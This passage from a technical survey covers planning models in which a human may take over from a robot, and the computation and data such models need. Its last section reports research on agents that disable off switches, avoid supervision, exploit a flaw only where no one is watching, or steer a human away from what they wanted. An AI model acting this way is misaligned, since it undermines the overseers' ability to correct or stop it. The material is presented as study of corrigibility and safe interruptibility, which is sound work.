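Researchers measure how much data it takes to learn an SSP in two ways. One is regret, the total extra cost compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. The 2020 algorithm by Tarbouriech and colleagues was the first whose regret grows more slowly than the number of trips $K$ in general SSPs. Its regret grows roughly with $\sqrt K$, so the average regret per trip halves when the number of trips quadruples. If a policy takes too long, the algorithm switches to one designed to reach the goal quickly. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) achieves the best possible worst-case regret with a form of Thompson sampling.

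Low regret does not leave the builder with one policy that is known to be good, since the agent may change policies even during a trip. The second measure is the number of samples needed to find such a policy. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, prove that in the worst case it is at least of the order of

$$\frac{B^3\,S\,A}{c_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

even with a simulator that can try any action in any state. $B$ is the optimal cost from the worst starting state, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable extra cost. They also give an algorithm that matches this up to logarithmic factors.

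In the crossing example, the number of attempts needed also grows cubically. To estimate the cost of crossing with a standard error of 1 minute, the builder needs about 200 attempts at $q=0.5$ and about 44,000 at $q=0.9$. Choosing the right route usually takes far fewer attempts. At $q=0.2$, six attempts put the threshold of $8/15$ two standard errors from $q$. At $q=0.5$, this takes about 900 attempts, but the wrong choice adds only 1 minute per trip.

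Four levels of autonomy multiply both $S$ and $A$ by four, so the bound grows by a factor of sixteen. A builder who already knows the task's own transition probabilities can avoid much of this by learning only $\lambda$ and $\tau$. This is another reason to model the human separately from the task.

The bound grows without limit as $c_{\min}$ approaches zero, and Chen and colleagues show that with zero-cost actions no finite amount of data may be enough. Suppose the robot can wait at the kerb at zero cost, and in 1,000 minutes of observation nobody has come to help. It's possible that nobody ever will, and also that someone carries a waiting robot to the door once in 10,000 minutes on average, at zero cost, which would make waiting the best policy. Longer observation could make that rate unlikely, but it couldn't rule out a lower one. If waiting costs 0.1 a minute, help has to come within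 100 minutes on average to beat the detour, and 300 minutes without help would make that unlikely. A reliable upper limit on how long the best policy takes would also make a finite amount of data enough.

A robot working with a real supervisor, unlike one using a simulator, can learn about a state only by reaching it. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed can then grow exponentially with the number of states, because a few rarely visited states may be extremely costly to escape. The growth becomes polynomial again if the agent can always go straight to the goal at a fixed cost. A human who will finish the job from any state provides this option, so the "no autonomy" level can make the model easier to learn as well as guaranteeing a proper policy.

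## Solving the model and the limits of computation

After estimating the takeover model, a builder still has to compute a policy from it. If the agent can observe everything that matters and the model lists every state, a computer can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states. But the number of states can grow very quickly, and the agent cannot observe some human behaviour.

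### Solving a model that lists every state

Guillot and Stauffer write the problem as a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints:

$$\min_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \bar C(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) - \sum_{s',a} \bar T(s \mid s',a)\,x(s',a) = [s=s_0] \ \text{ for each } s \neq g.$$

Here $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ during a trip. The constraint makes the agent leave each state as often as it enters, counting the start of the trip as one entry. If every state has a path to the goal and no loop has a negative cost, the corner solutions of this program correspond to deterministic, stationary proper policies.

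In the crossing example, an attempt costs $2+5q$ on average, an override returns the robot to the kerb, and the detour costs 10. The only constraint is $(1-q)\,x_{\text{cross}} + x_{\text{detour}} = 1$. At $q=0.5$, the solution is two attempts and no detours, at a cost of 9.

The same program lets a builder limit how often the human has to step in. The plan above causes one override per trip on average. If the builder allows an average of only half an override, the solution averages one attempt and half a detour per trip, at a cost of 9.5. Each time the robot is at the kerb, it tries to cross with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes the detour. The robot could instead try to cross once and take the detour if overridden. This plan has the same average cost and needs no random choice, but the state must then record whether an override has happened.

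The time needed to solve a linear program also grows polynomially with the number of digits in the costs and probabilities. Value iteration can be much more sensitive to their values. With the footbridge closed, its error at the kerb shrinks by a factor of $q$ in each sweep. Halving the error takes one sweep at $q=0.5$ and 693 at $q=0.999$, and adding another nine to $q$ multiplies the number of sweeps by about ten. In the worst case, value iteration takes exponential time, and so does policy iteration when there is no discounting. Guillot and Stauffer still call them the methods of choice for medium-sized problems.

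A 2017 paper called it a major open problem whether any method can solve the model in a number of steps that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone. Policy iteration is such a method when the discount rate is fixed, and therefore also when every step has a fixed chance of a takeover that ends the task.

### Searching only part of the model

Value iteration updates every state, including those a good plan would never visit. Heuristic search begins at the start state and uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining cost, for states it has not yet examined.

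LAO* follows the best policy found so far until it reaches unexamined states. It then adds them to the model and updates the costs of the states that lead to them. Once the policy leads only to examined states, LAO* repeats the Bellman update on those states until their costs converge. If the policy changes and leads to an unexamined state, the search resumes.

Labelled real-time dynamic programming simulates trips from the start state. On each trip it takes the action that currently looks best and updates the estimated cost of every state it visits. It labels a state as solved once the estimates have settled for that state and for every state the policy can reach from it. Later trips end when they reach a solved state.

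Both methods find an optimal policy, to within a chosen tolerance, if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true optimal cost. At $q=0.2$, for example, crossing costs 3.75, so if a map shows that the detour takes at least 8 minutes, the search can ignore every state along it.

An obvious heuristic for the extended model is $V_0$, the optimal cost of the original task with no human. It is cheap to compute because it ignores levels of autonomy and attention. It is also admissible if takeovers only make the task harder, but a helpful human can bring the true cost below it. For a supervised action, it is enough that

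$$h(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_0(s') - \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,V_0(s'),$$

where $h$ is the human cost of one override. The right-hand side is the cost that the takeover saves by leaving the task in a better state than the agent's own action would have. The builder must also charge the full action cost whenever an action runs, keep the other costs non-negative, add no new task actions and meet the two standard conditions for an SSP. When the human performs the action at $l_0$, the same inequality must hold for the cost of that help. Value iteration started from $V_0$ can then only raise the values, and it converges to the optimal cost of the extended model, so $V_0$ can't exceed that cost.

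The condition holds at any human cost if the supervisor returns the robot to the kerb, but it may fail if the supervisor carries the robot to the door. Suppose traffic stops half of all attempts, so that $V_0=4$ at the kerb. If the supervisor overrides half the attempts and carries the robot to the door at a human cost of 0.5 each time, the true cost satisfies $V = 2 + 0.25 + 0.25V$, so $V=3$. $V_0$ exceeds this, and would be admissible only if each override cost at least 2.

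An estimate that is too high can make the search miss the best plan. Suppose the robot is at a junction one minute from this kerb and can also take a path straight to the door in 4.5 minutes. If the estimate at the kerb is 4 minutes, the route by the kerb seems to take 5, so the search chooses the path and never examines the kerb, even though that route actually takes 4 minutes.

The remedy is to compute the heuristic as though the agent could always choose who acts:

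$$V_L(s) = \min_a \min\Big\{ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_L(s'),\;\; C(s,a) + h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,V_L(s') \Big\}.$$

Chance decides between the two cases, and an average of two values is never below the smaller one, so $V_L$ is admissible however often the human takes over. At the kerb, $V_L$ is 2.5, and the search finds the better plan. If $\tau$ and $h$ depend on attention or time, the builder can use the most favourable case.

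When the human's type is hidden, the builder can solve the model separately for each type and average the optimal costs. This average is also a lower bound on the true optimal cost, because knowing the type can't make the best plan worse. For the supervisor who was equally likely to be attentive or lax, the bound is 6.9 and the true optimum is 9.5.

### How the model grows

Suppose the task has 10,000 states. If the builder adds to each state the most recent level of autonomy (four possible values), the level of attention (five possible values) and a clock with 60 ticks, the extended model has $10{,}000 \times 4 \times 5 \times 60 = 12$ million states.

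The builder can solve the larger model in advance on a modern computer, but not while the robot waits at the kerb. Storing one value per state takes about 96 megabytes. If the robot has five task actions, each available at four levels and each with ten possible results, there are 2.4 billion transitions. A program that processes 100 million transitions per second needs 24 seconds for a sweep. The original task, with five actions and two results for each, has 100,000 transitions, so a sweep takes a millisecond.

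Some additions to the model require less computation than they appear to. If every action moves a deadline clock forward, the value at each tick depends only on later ticks, so the solver can work back from the last tick and update each state once. If the last level of autonomy affects neither the human's response nor the costs, leaving it out reduces the model to 3 million states.

Solving the model takes far more computation when attention is hidden, because the agent needs a probability for each of the five levels instead of a single level. Even if the builder rounds these probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 1,001 possible beliefs, and the model grows from 12 million states to 2.4 billion. Rounding to the nearest twentieth gives 10,626 beliefs.

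Each new variable multiplies the number of states. Twenty doors that may be open or closed give about a million combinations, and forty give about a trillion. Ten supervisors with five attention levels each give nearly ten million combinations before the model includes any task. *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling* (Rintanen, 2016) uses the example of a set of blocks that can stand on the table or on one another. The description grows only with the cube of the number of blocks, but nine blocks have 4,596,553 arrangements.

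Planners usually work from such compact descriptions. Pineda and Zilberstein, citing Littman, note that deciding from a compact description whether a plan exists is EXPTIME-complete. This means an algorithm can decide it in exponential time, and every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into it. Therefore, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

This result is consistent with the polynomial-time result for listed models, where running time is measured against the size of the list rather than the description. For a task with twenty doors, the list has about a million entries while the description has twenty. Rintanen points out that a short description does not change the amount of work in the worst case. It saves work only when the task has regularities that a solver can use.

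### The harder cases

Complexity results depend on what the agent observes, how the input describes the model and how long the task may last. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. The last column gives the complexity of deciding whether any plan meets a given target.

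| Problem | Input | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| SSP with everything visible | List of states | Polynomial time |
| SSP with everything visible | Variables | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reaching a goal for certain with partial observation | Variables | Doubly exponential time |
| POMDP with a short time limit | List of states | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with deterministic transitions | List of states | NP-complete |
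| Helping a human with a hidden goal, with a short time limit | List of states | PSPACE-complete, even with deterministic transitions |
| Optimal policy for a POMDP with no time limit | List of states | Undecidable |
| Stochastic shortest path game | List of states | No polynomial algorithm known in 2023 |

A short time limit here means one that grows no faster than the size of the model. With no time limit, optimal planning for POMDPs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy meets a given target, such as reaching the goal with probability above 0.9. An algorithm can still decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, although this may take exponential time.

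Of these results, the one on hidden goals is closest to the takeover problem. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, by Fern and Tadepalli, models a human and a computer assistant that take turns to act. The assistant sees the state and the human's actions, and has a model of how the human behaves under each possible goal. It doesn't know which goal the human has, but that goal never changes. Even with so little hidden information, and even when every action has only one possible result, the problem is as hard as a general POMDP with the same time limit, because the human's random choices can take the place of chance in the environment.

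The proof uses a logical formula with several clauses. The human sets some of its variables at random, the assistant sets the others in turn, and the human's hidden goal is to make one particular clause true. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if that clause is true at the end. It can be sure of the reward only if it can make every clause true whatever values the human picks. Deciding whether it can do this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Fern and Tadepalli call the resulting cases pathological, because the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information.

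When the human is an opponent who sees the agent's choices, the model becomes a game, which is hard to solve because both sides have to plan at once. *Should Sports Professionals Consider Their Adversary's Strategy?* recommends strategy iteration, which fixes the agent's policy, finds the opponent's most harmful response, improves one of the agent's actions and repeats. The method always finishes and is efficient in practice. No polynomial algorithm for these games in general was known in 2023, though one may exist and may have been found since. Polynomial algorithms do exist for games with a fixed discount factor, and they also cover a takeover game in which every step has at least a fixed chance of ending the task.

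### Which results apply to takeover

A hardness result for a large class of problems doesn't show that every smaller class inside it is hard. For example, driver attention is usually a POMDP problem, but the message planner of Wray and colleagues has one simple hidden variable and a time limit, so the general result for POMDPs doesn't prove that this planner's problem is hard. The same limit applies when Saisubramanian and colleagues infer from POMDPs in general that their problem may be undecidable if the agent gets noisy clues about its goals.

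When the agent can observe everything, an extended model is an SSP, and with $q=0$ it is the original SSP. Planning with takeover therefore belongs to the same complexity class as planning without it, whether the states are listed individually or described by variables.

The proof by Fern and Tadepalli can be adapted to takeover by a human whose type is hidden. The agent chooses a value for its variable. The human then takes control with certainty, records whether this has made their hidden clause true, and sets the next variable at random. The human's type affects only $\tau$. If every step costs 1 and an untrue clause adds 1 at the end, the agent can achieve the minimum cost only if it can make every clause true. Planning for a human of fixed but hidden type is therefore PSPACE-hard, even if the task always ends after a known number of steps. This argument doesn't directly cover a supervisor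 whose type affects only how often they override.

Undecidability is less of a threat to many takeover models, because the agent often has a way out. Suppose it can finish the task from any state at an expected cost of at most $D$, whatever the human's type, and each step costs at least $c_{\min}$. An optimal plan costs at most $D$, so the chance that it is still running after $N$ steps is at most $D/(Nc_{\min})$. If the agent follows the plan for $N$ steps and then takes the way out, the extra cost is at most

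$$\frac{D^2}{N c_{\min}}.$$

With $D=10$ and $c_{\min}=2$, a limit of 500 steps adds at most 0.1. The builder can therefore get as close to the optimum as desired by solving a finite problem instead of the endless one. The finite problem may still be very large, but at the crossing it is small because the robot only has to count overrides.

Even a PSPACE-complete problem can have a simple rule that works well. Fern and Tadepalli also study assistants whose help the human can ignore without penalty, such as one that opens doors or suggests folders. They assume that the human is competent without help and accepts any suggestion that suits the goal. Finding the best plan is still PSPACE-complete in general. Under the simple rule, the assistant eliminates goals that the human's actions contradict, then makes the suggestion that suits the set of remaining goals with the highest total starting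 probability. Each refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, the human refuses at most three suggestions.

More generally, the expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goal distribution in bits. For four goals with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the limit is 1.75. It rises to 2 for an assistant that wrongly treats the four as equally likely. In some problems, the expected number of refusals is at least half the entropy for any assistant, so the rule's guarantee is within a factor of two of the best possible. The rule has no such guarantee at the crossing, where each override costs the supervisor 5 and wastes an attempt.

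### Splitting the problem

The two-level handover planner described earlier avoids a large joint model by solving the driver's response separately from the route. In the 12-million-state example, the attention levels and clock make a subproblem of 300 states. Solving it for 100 typical situations would involve 30,000 states, and the route planner needs another 40,000. However, the route planner no longer tracks attention between handovers, so it can't respond to a tired driver by choosing a longer road.

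Planning for a fleet can be split into one problem per robot. In *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues treat each task as its own Markov decision process when the tasks compete only for shared resources, which could include a supervisor's time. Ten robots with 1,000 states each have $10^{30}$ joint states, but modeling them separately requires only 10,000 states in total. The method gives approximately optimal plans, but it requires that each task's value and the effects of its actions don't depend on the other tasks. Two robots that block each other at a crossing would break that condition.

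### Continuous time instead of clock ticks

Finer clock ticks make a model more precise but also larger. A planner with five-second ticks can't represent a rule that changes 3.6 seconds before a deadline, but using ticks of a tenth of a second for a one-minute clock multiplies the number of states by 600. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) avoids ticks by storing, for each state, the best expected reward as a function of the time left. Its planner chooses whether a human or a team of agents should make a decision before a deadline.

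The model has seven states, which record who has control, whether someone has made a decision, whether the other side agrees, and whether the task is finished. Either side can transfer control, decide, try to resolve a disagreement or carry out the decision, and each action takes a random amount of time. In one solution, the agents should hand the decision to the human if more than 3.9 seconds remain. A human who has control should try to decide if more than 3.6 seconds remain and should otherwise give control back to the agents, who decide faster but less well. Resolving a disagreement over the agents' decision takes about nine seconds on average and is worthwhile only if at least 14.8 seconds remain.

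Schurr and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated disaster with six fire engines, a simulated human and 8.7 seconds until the fires spread. Over 50 runs, it saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's disputed decision. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. The tests did not measure how long the plans took to compute. Schurr and colleagues say that earlier methods with clock ticks could handle only a few ticks. Computers can now solve much larger models. Dividing a 20-second deadline into ticks of a tenth of a second would expand a seven-state model to only 1,400 states.

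The evidence on speed comes from the solver that RIAACT uses. Marecki, Koenig and Tambe report in *A Fast Analytical Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Real-Valued Resources* that it was substantially faster than the leading method of the time on a Mars rover problem, with a guarantee on the quality of the policy. The solver replaces each duration with a phase-type distribution, a series of exponential waiting times. For example, nine waits averaging a third of a second each have a total mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, the values Schurr and colleagues assume for most human actions.

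The method is less suitable when durations are nearly fixed. A duration with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds needs at least 900 waits, and each wait adds a state. *Dealing with Zero Density Using Piecewise Phase-type Approximation* (Koreňciak, Krčál and Řehák, 2014) describes the same problem for durations that can't fall in some range. For a driver who never responds in the first second after an alarm, for example, an ordinary clock may be simpler.

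### Replanning with a simpler model

A robot can also plan with a simplified model and replan when something unexpected happens. FF-Replan, which did unexpectedly well in a planning competition, replaces each action whose outcome is uncertain with one whose outcome is fixed, then solves the resulting problem with a fast deterministic planner. Pineda and Zilberstein describe two common ways to make this replacement, and both are risky when a human may take control.

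One way to simplify the model is to keep only the most likely result of each action. This drops any takeover with a probability below one half, however harmful. A robot would cross even if 1% of attempts ended with a supervisor parking it permanently. Another way is to treat every result as a separate action that the agent can choose. A robot would then count on a passer-by to carry it to the door, even if that happened on only one trip in a hundred.

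As a compromise, Pineda and Zilberstein propose a planner that allows for up to $k$ unlikely results, called exceptions, and ignores any after that. This multiplies the number of states by $k+1$. Suppose $q=0.6$ at the crossing and the builder labels overrides as exceptions. The true cost of crossing is 12.5 and the detour's is 10, so the robot should take the detour.

| Overrides planned for | Estimated cost of crossing | Choice |
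|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Cross |
| 1 | 8 | Cross |
| 2 | 9.8 | Cross |
| 3 | 10.9 | Detour |

A robot that plans for two overrides first tries to cross, which is the best choice by its own estimate. Each override returns it to the kerb, where its plan still gives the action for a robot that has met no exceptions, so it keeps trying to cross until it succeeds. Its average cost is 12.5, although its estimate is always 9.8. Pineda and Zilberstein acknowledge that almost no replanning method can guarantee much about the quality of its plans.

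The quality of the plan depends heavily on which results the simplified model keeps. In one test problem, a car may get a flat tyre after any move, and only some places have a spare. Planning as though every move causes a flat tyre gives the optimal route, however large the map. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore choose the simplification on small versions of a problem and reuse it on large ones. A builder could do the same with takeovers, but the best simplification depends on the supervisor. If the robot assumes that every crossing leads to an override, it takes the detour, which is right at $q=0.6$ but adds 6.25 minutes at $q=0.2$.

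Choosing only the next action doesn't by itself make planning easier. Rintanen observes that to pick a first action that meets some standard, an agent has to establish that a complete plan meeting that standard exists. Replanning saves time by lowering the standard, for example by ignoring what happens beyond the next ten steps. With an impatient supervisor, the override that matters may come at the eleventh step, which such a planner would ignore.

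### Limiting what the agent observes

When the human's state is hidden, the number of possible beliefs usually determines the size of the model. The goal-uncertain SSP of Saisubramanian and colleagues keeps that number finite by allowing only observations that are certain or uninformative. A builder can do something similar by updating the belief only after clear events and ignoring weak evidence, such as readings from a poor eye tracker, but the agent then reacts later to changes in the human. The builder can also make the evidence certain, for example by having the supervisor log in by name, and use an ordinary SSP.

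## Whether the plan leads the agent to seek or avoid the human

Once the model includes human takeover, the plan that minimises cost also determines how often the human can intervene. That plan may keep the robot away from its supervisor or leave the supervisor to do the robot's work.

### How the preference arises

In a variant of the crossing example, there is no traffic and the supervisor carries the robot to the door after an override. A supervised crossing costs 2, plus a human cost of $h$ if there is an override, so its expected cost is $2+hq$. The robot can also cross unsupervised, which costs 4 because it has to move more slowly when nobody is watching.

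If the builder sets $h$ to 0, the supervised crossing costs 2 at every $q$, so the robot always relies on supervision, even if the supervisor has to carry it on every trip. If $h$ is 5, the supervised crossing costs more than 4 when $q$ exceeds 0.4, and the robot then avoids supervision.

More generally, leaving aside any cost of the level itself, a supervised action has expected cost

$$C + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') + q\,G, \qquad G = h + \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

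$G$ is the extra cost of an override. The agent gains from anything that lowers $q$ when $G$ is positive, and from anything that raises $q$ when $G$ is negative.

Suppose traffic stops half of the attempts that nobody overrides, and the robot can cross only under supervision. The expected cost is then $(2+hq)/(0.5+0.5q)$. With $h=0$, it falls from 3.3 at $q=0.2$ to 2.2 at $q=0.8$. If looking stuck would raise $q$ from 0.2 to 0.8, the robot could justify spending up to a minute per attempt on it. With $h=5$, the expected cost rises from 5 to 6.7 over the same range. The robot has no preference only at $h=2$, where the expected cost is 4 at every $q$.

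*Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same pattern for a shutdown button. It recounts a 2015 result by Soares and colleagues about an agent that has one objective before somebody presses the button and another afterwards. The agent has an incentive to prevent the press if it expects more from the first objective, and to cause the press if it expects more from the second.

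### When each behaviour is wanted

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, give the machine a cost for overrides that is separate from the human's. They suggest that a self-driving car should usually avoid forcing its driver to take over, so the designer might penalise overrides. In an aircraft, the designer might instead reward the machine for safely triggering an override when the pilot is becoming inattentive.

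At the crossing, avoiding supervision is reasonable if the supervisor's overrides are needless. But the robot avoids supervision where the supervisor overrides most, and those may be the most dangerous places. If one override in a hundred prevents a collision with a cost of 100, then at $q=0.5$ the expected cost of crossing unsupervised is $4 + 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 4.5$, the same as crossing under supervision. If more than one override in a hundred prevents such a collision, the robot should stay supervised.

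Records of supervised crossings can hide this risk. If the supervisor stops the most dangerous attempts, the uninterrupted ones look safer than unsupervised crossings would be. If a builder estimates $T$ from the uninterrupted attempts and uses it for the unsupervised level, avoiding the supervisor will look better than it is.

### Planning as if nobody will intervene

One way to remove the preference is to keep interruptions out of what the agent optimises. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a higher reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it has an unintended incentive to stay indoors.

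"Safely Interruptible Agents" models an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though no interruption will happen again. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property, because it values each action on the assumption that the agent will choose the best action next. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that comes next, so forced actions affect its estimates. Replacing each forced action in the calculation with one drawn from the agent's own policy makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Both proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so the probability of interruption may approach 1 only gradually.

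A planner can get the same effect by solving the original SSP. In the variant, the robot then always accepts supervision, because the supervised crossing appears to cost 2. But at $q=0.9$ and $h=5$, the true cost of the supervised crossing is 6.5, 2.5 more than crossing unsupervised. The error can be much larger if the supervisor returns the robot to the kerb, as in the basic crossing example. The builder can measure this loss by evaluating the chosen policy in the extended model.

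Langlois and Everitt tested both kinds of learning on two small grids. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random. The Q-learning agent left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Agents trained with standard Sarsa or an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy with the highest reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each method treated both interruptions alike, although the designer would want the agent to ignore the possibility of being stopped by the supervisor and plan for the whisky's effects.

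The designer can separate the whisky's effect from the supervisor's interventions by including only the whisky's effect in the transition probabilities. Someone building a takeover model likewise has to choose whether to include each cause of lost control, such as a gust of wind or a supervisor's override.

In another test, a supervisor checked the agent's policy in simulation before letting it act in reality. The task had a flaw that the agent could exploit for extra reward, and the supervisor stopped the agent if it did so in the simulation. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both places, so the supervisor caught it. Sarsa worked only in the simulation, where there was no oversight. The evolution strategy completed the task as intended in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the highest reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be the best of these for a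 designer, despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious.

Ignoring overrides gives the agent no reason to preserve oversight either. The robot would cross unsupervised at every value of $q$ if doing so cost 1.9 instead of 4. Such an agent also cannot prepare for an interruption it knows is coming, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every day. Orseau and Armstrong leave that case open.

Causal indifference lets an agent prepare for an instruction without trying to influence whether it comes. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as planning for worlds with and without the instruction while ignoring the agent's effect on which one occurs. A builder can approximate this in the variant by assuming the same override probability for both ways of crossing. With a probability of 0.5, the supervised crossing costs 4.5 and the unsupervised one 6.5, so the robot accepts supervision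 but still counts the supervisor's effort. In longer tasks, a fixed probability per step would still lead the agent to favour routes with fewer steps.

### Treating an override as evidence

An agent may also have a reason to accept an override if the human has information it lacks. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain how good the action is.

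Suppose crossing is worth 4 to the human with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth $2.8-1.8=1$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human who knows the true value will stop only the harmful crossings, so deferring is worth 2.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

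If the human instead makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth $2.8-4.6e$, so the robot should act without asking once $e$ exceeds about 0.39. If the human decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 0.5. A takeover model with a fixed $q$ treats the human like the coin toss, because the chance of an override doesn't depend on whether the action is harmful. To give the robot a reason to defer, the builder has to add the unknown value of the action to the model and let the override probability depend on it.

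For a robot whose belief about the value $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the exact condition for deferring is

$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] > |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$, and $\pi'(U)$ is how fast that probability rises with $U$. A correction is a human decision that reverses the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the human's choices track the action's value, and less reason when it is confident and the human often reverses it. For example, a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

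Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants would strengthen its reason to defer but make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

Later work narrows the result further. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a robot supervised by a human of limited rationality will stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants. They also show that a person who must choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time. The person then looks irrational to the robot, which can weaken the robot's reason to defer.

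Even when the human is rational, always waiting for the human's decision may not be the agent's best plan. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot helps to delete files using code that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. The human knows which version is running, and the robot knows which version the code fits. The robot can do better by waiting with only one kind of code and acting without permission with the other, because the human can then infer from the wait which kind of code it is and make a better-informed decision.

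### When the human's preferences change along the way

Çelikok and colleagues study a human who overrides the machine and later regrets it. In their example, the human asks a self-driving car to go to a vegan restaurant, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The human prefers the vegan meal from a distance, but at the shop they take control and stop for a doughnut.

The model uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $t$ steps away by $1+\gamma t$. In one example, $\gamma=7.5$, a doughnut is worth 2, and a vegan meal three steps further on is worth 10. Five steps before the doughnut shop, the discounted values are 0.05 for the doughnut and 0.16 for the meal. At the door, they are 2 and 0.43, so the preference reverses. Under exponential discounting at 0.95 per step, the meal has the higher value throughout.

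At each step the machine proposes a move, and the human either allows it or overrides it at a cost. The machine doesn't know this cost or the human's $\gamma$, so it learns about them from the overrides. A route that avoids the shop takes two extra steps. The simulations with a strongly inconsistent human gave three results:

| Human's cost of overriding | What the machine learned to do |
|---|---|
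| 0.2 or less | Follow the human's route to the doughnut shop |
| About 0.21 to 0.4 | Take the detour after an override on the direct route |
| 0.4 or more | Take the direct route, which the human no longer interrupts |

In the middle case, predicting overrides helped the human reach the restaurant they had asked for. But the human allowed the detour because overriding it wasn't worth the effort, which doesn't mean they agreed with it. A machine with an incorrect model of the human's goal could use the same method to steer them away from something they had good reason to want.

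A second simulation, with a similar risk, used the food-and-shelter task from Dimitrakakis and colleagues. The human overestimated the chance that a move would fail. The machine, which had the correct model, learned which moves the human would accept and did better than the human alone. When Çelikok and colleagues swapped the models, giving the human the correct one, the machine learned from the overrides to act much as the human would.

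In both simulations, the human could override any move, so the machine could reduce overrides only by proposing moves that the human would allow. A robot that may choose an unsupervised level can also reduce overrides by choosing that level, which does not improve its behaviour.

### Keeping the choice out of the cost function

A builder can remove that other way by using the autonomy profile $\kappa$ of Basich and colleagues to forbid the unsupervised level wherever supervision matters. The planner then cannot choose that level there, however much time or human effort it would save. In the variant with $h=5$, forbidding the unsupervised crossing at $q=0.6$ raises the cost of a trip from 4 to 5.

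The robot can still prefer places where the limit doesn't apply. If it may cross unsupervised at a side road for a total cost of 4.5, it will go there once $q$ exceeds 0.5, so the builder has to check which routes the limits don't cover. Gated exploration, which lets the human loosen $\kappa$, needs the same check each time it adds a level.

A large penalty is a less reliable substitute. Suppose the footbridge is closed, each override costs 5 and returns the robot to the kerb, and $q$ is 0.95. Crossing under supervision then costs 135, while crossing unsupervised with a penalty of 100 costs 104, so the robot will still cross unsupervised. No finite penalty works for every $q$ below 1, because the supervised cost grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1.

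*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals, in descending order of weight: deference to the human, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and the task. Nayebi proves that, in a game with a single decision, an optimal agent always waits for the human if the gaps between the weights are large enough. The proof requires a known bound on the task's value, which an SSP may not have. The agent waits no matter how irrational the human is, so it would also wait for the toddler.

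Benavoli and colleagues instead give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. This works like a hard limit, and the designer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty would be enough.

### What counts as human control

Limits on autonomy can ensure that somebody is watching, but not that this person can stop the robot or will know when to. Carey and Everitt define three conditions for control over shutdown:

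- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human asks, including in situations where the human would not normally ask.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral outcome, on average.

An agent that meets all three conditions provably has a non-negative expected value for the human. Without caution, an agent could make switching it off too harmful.

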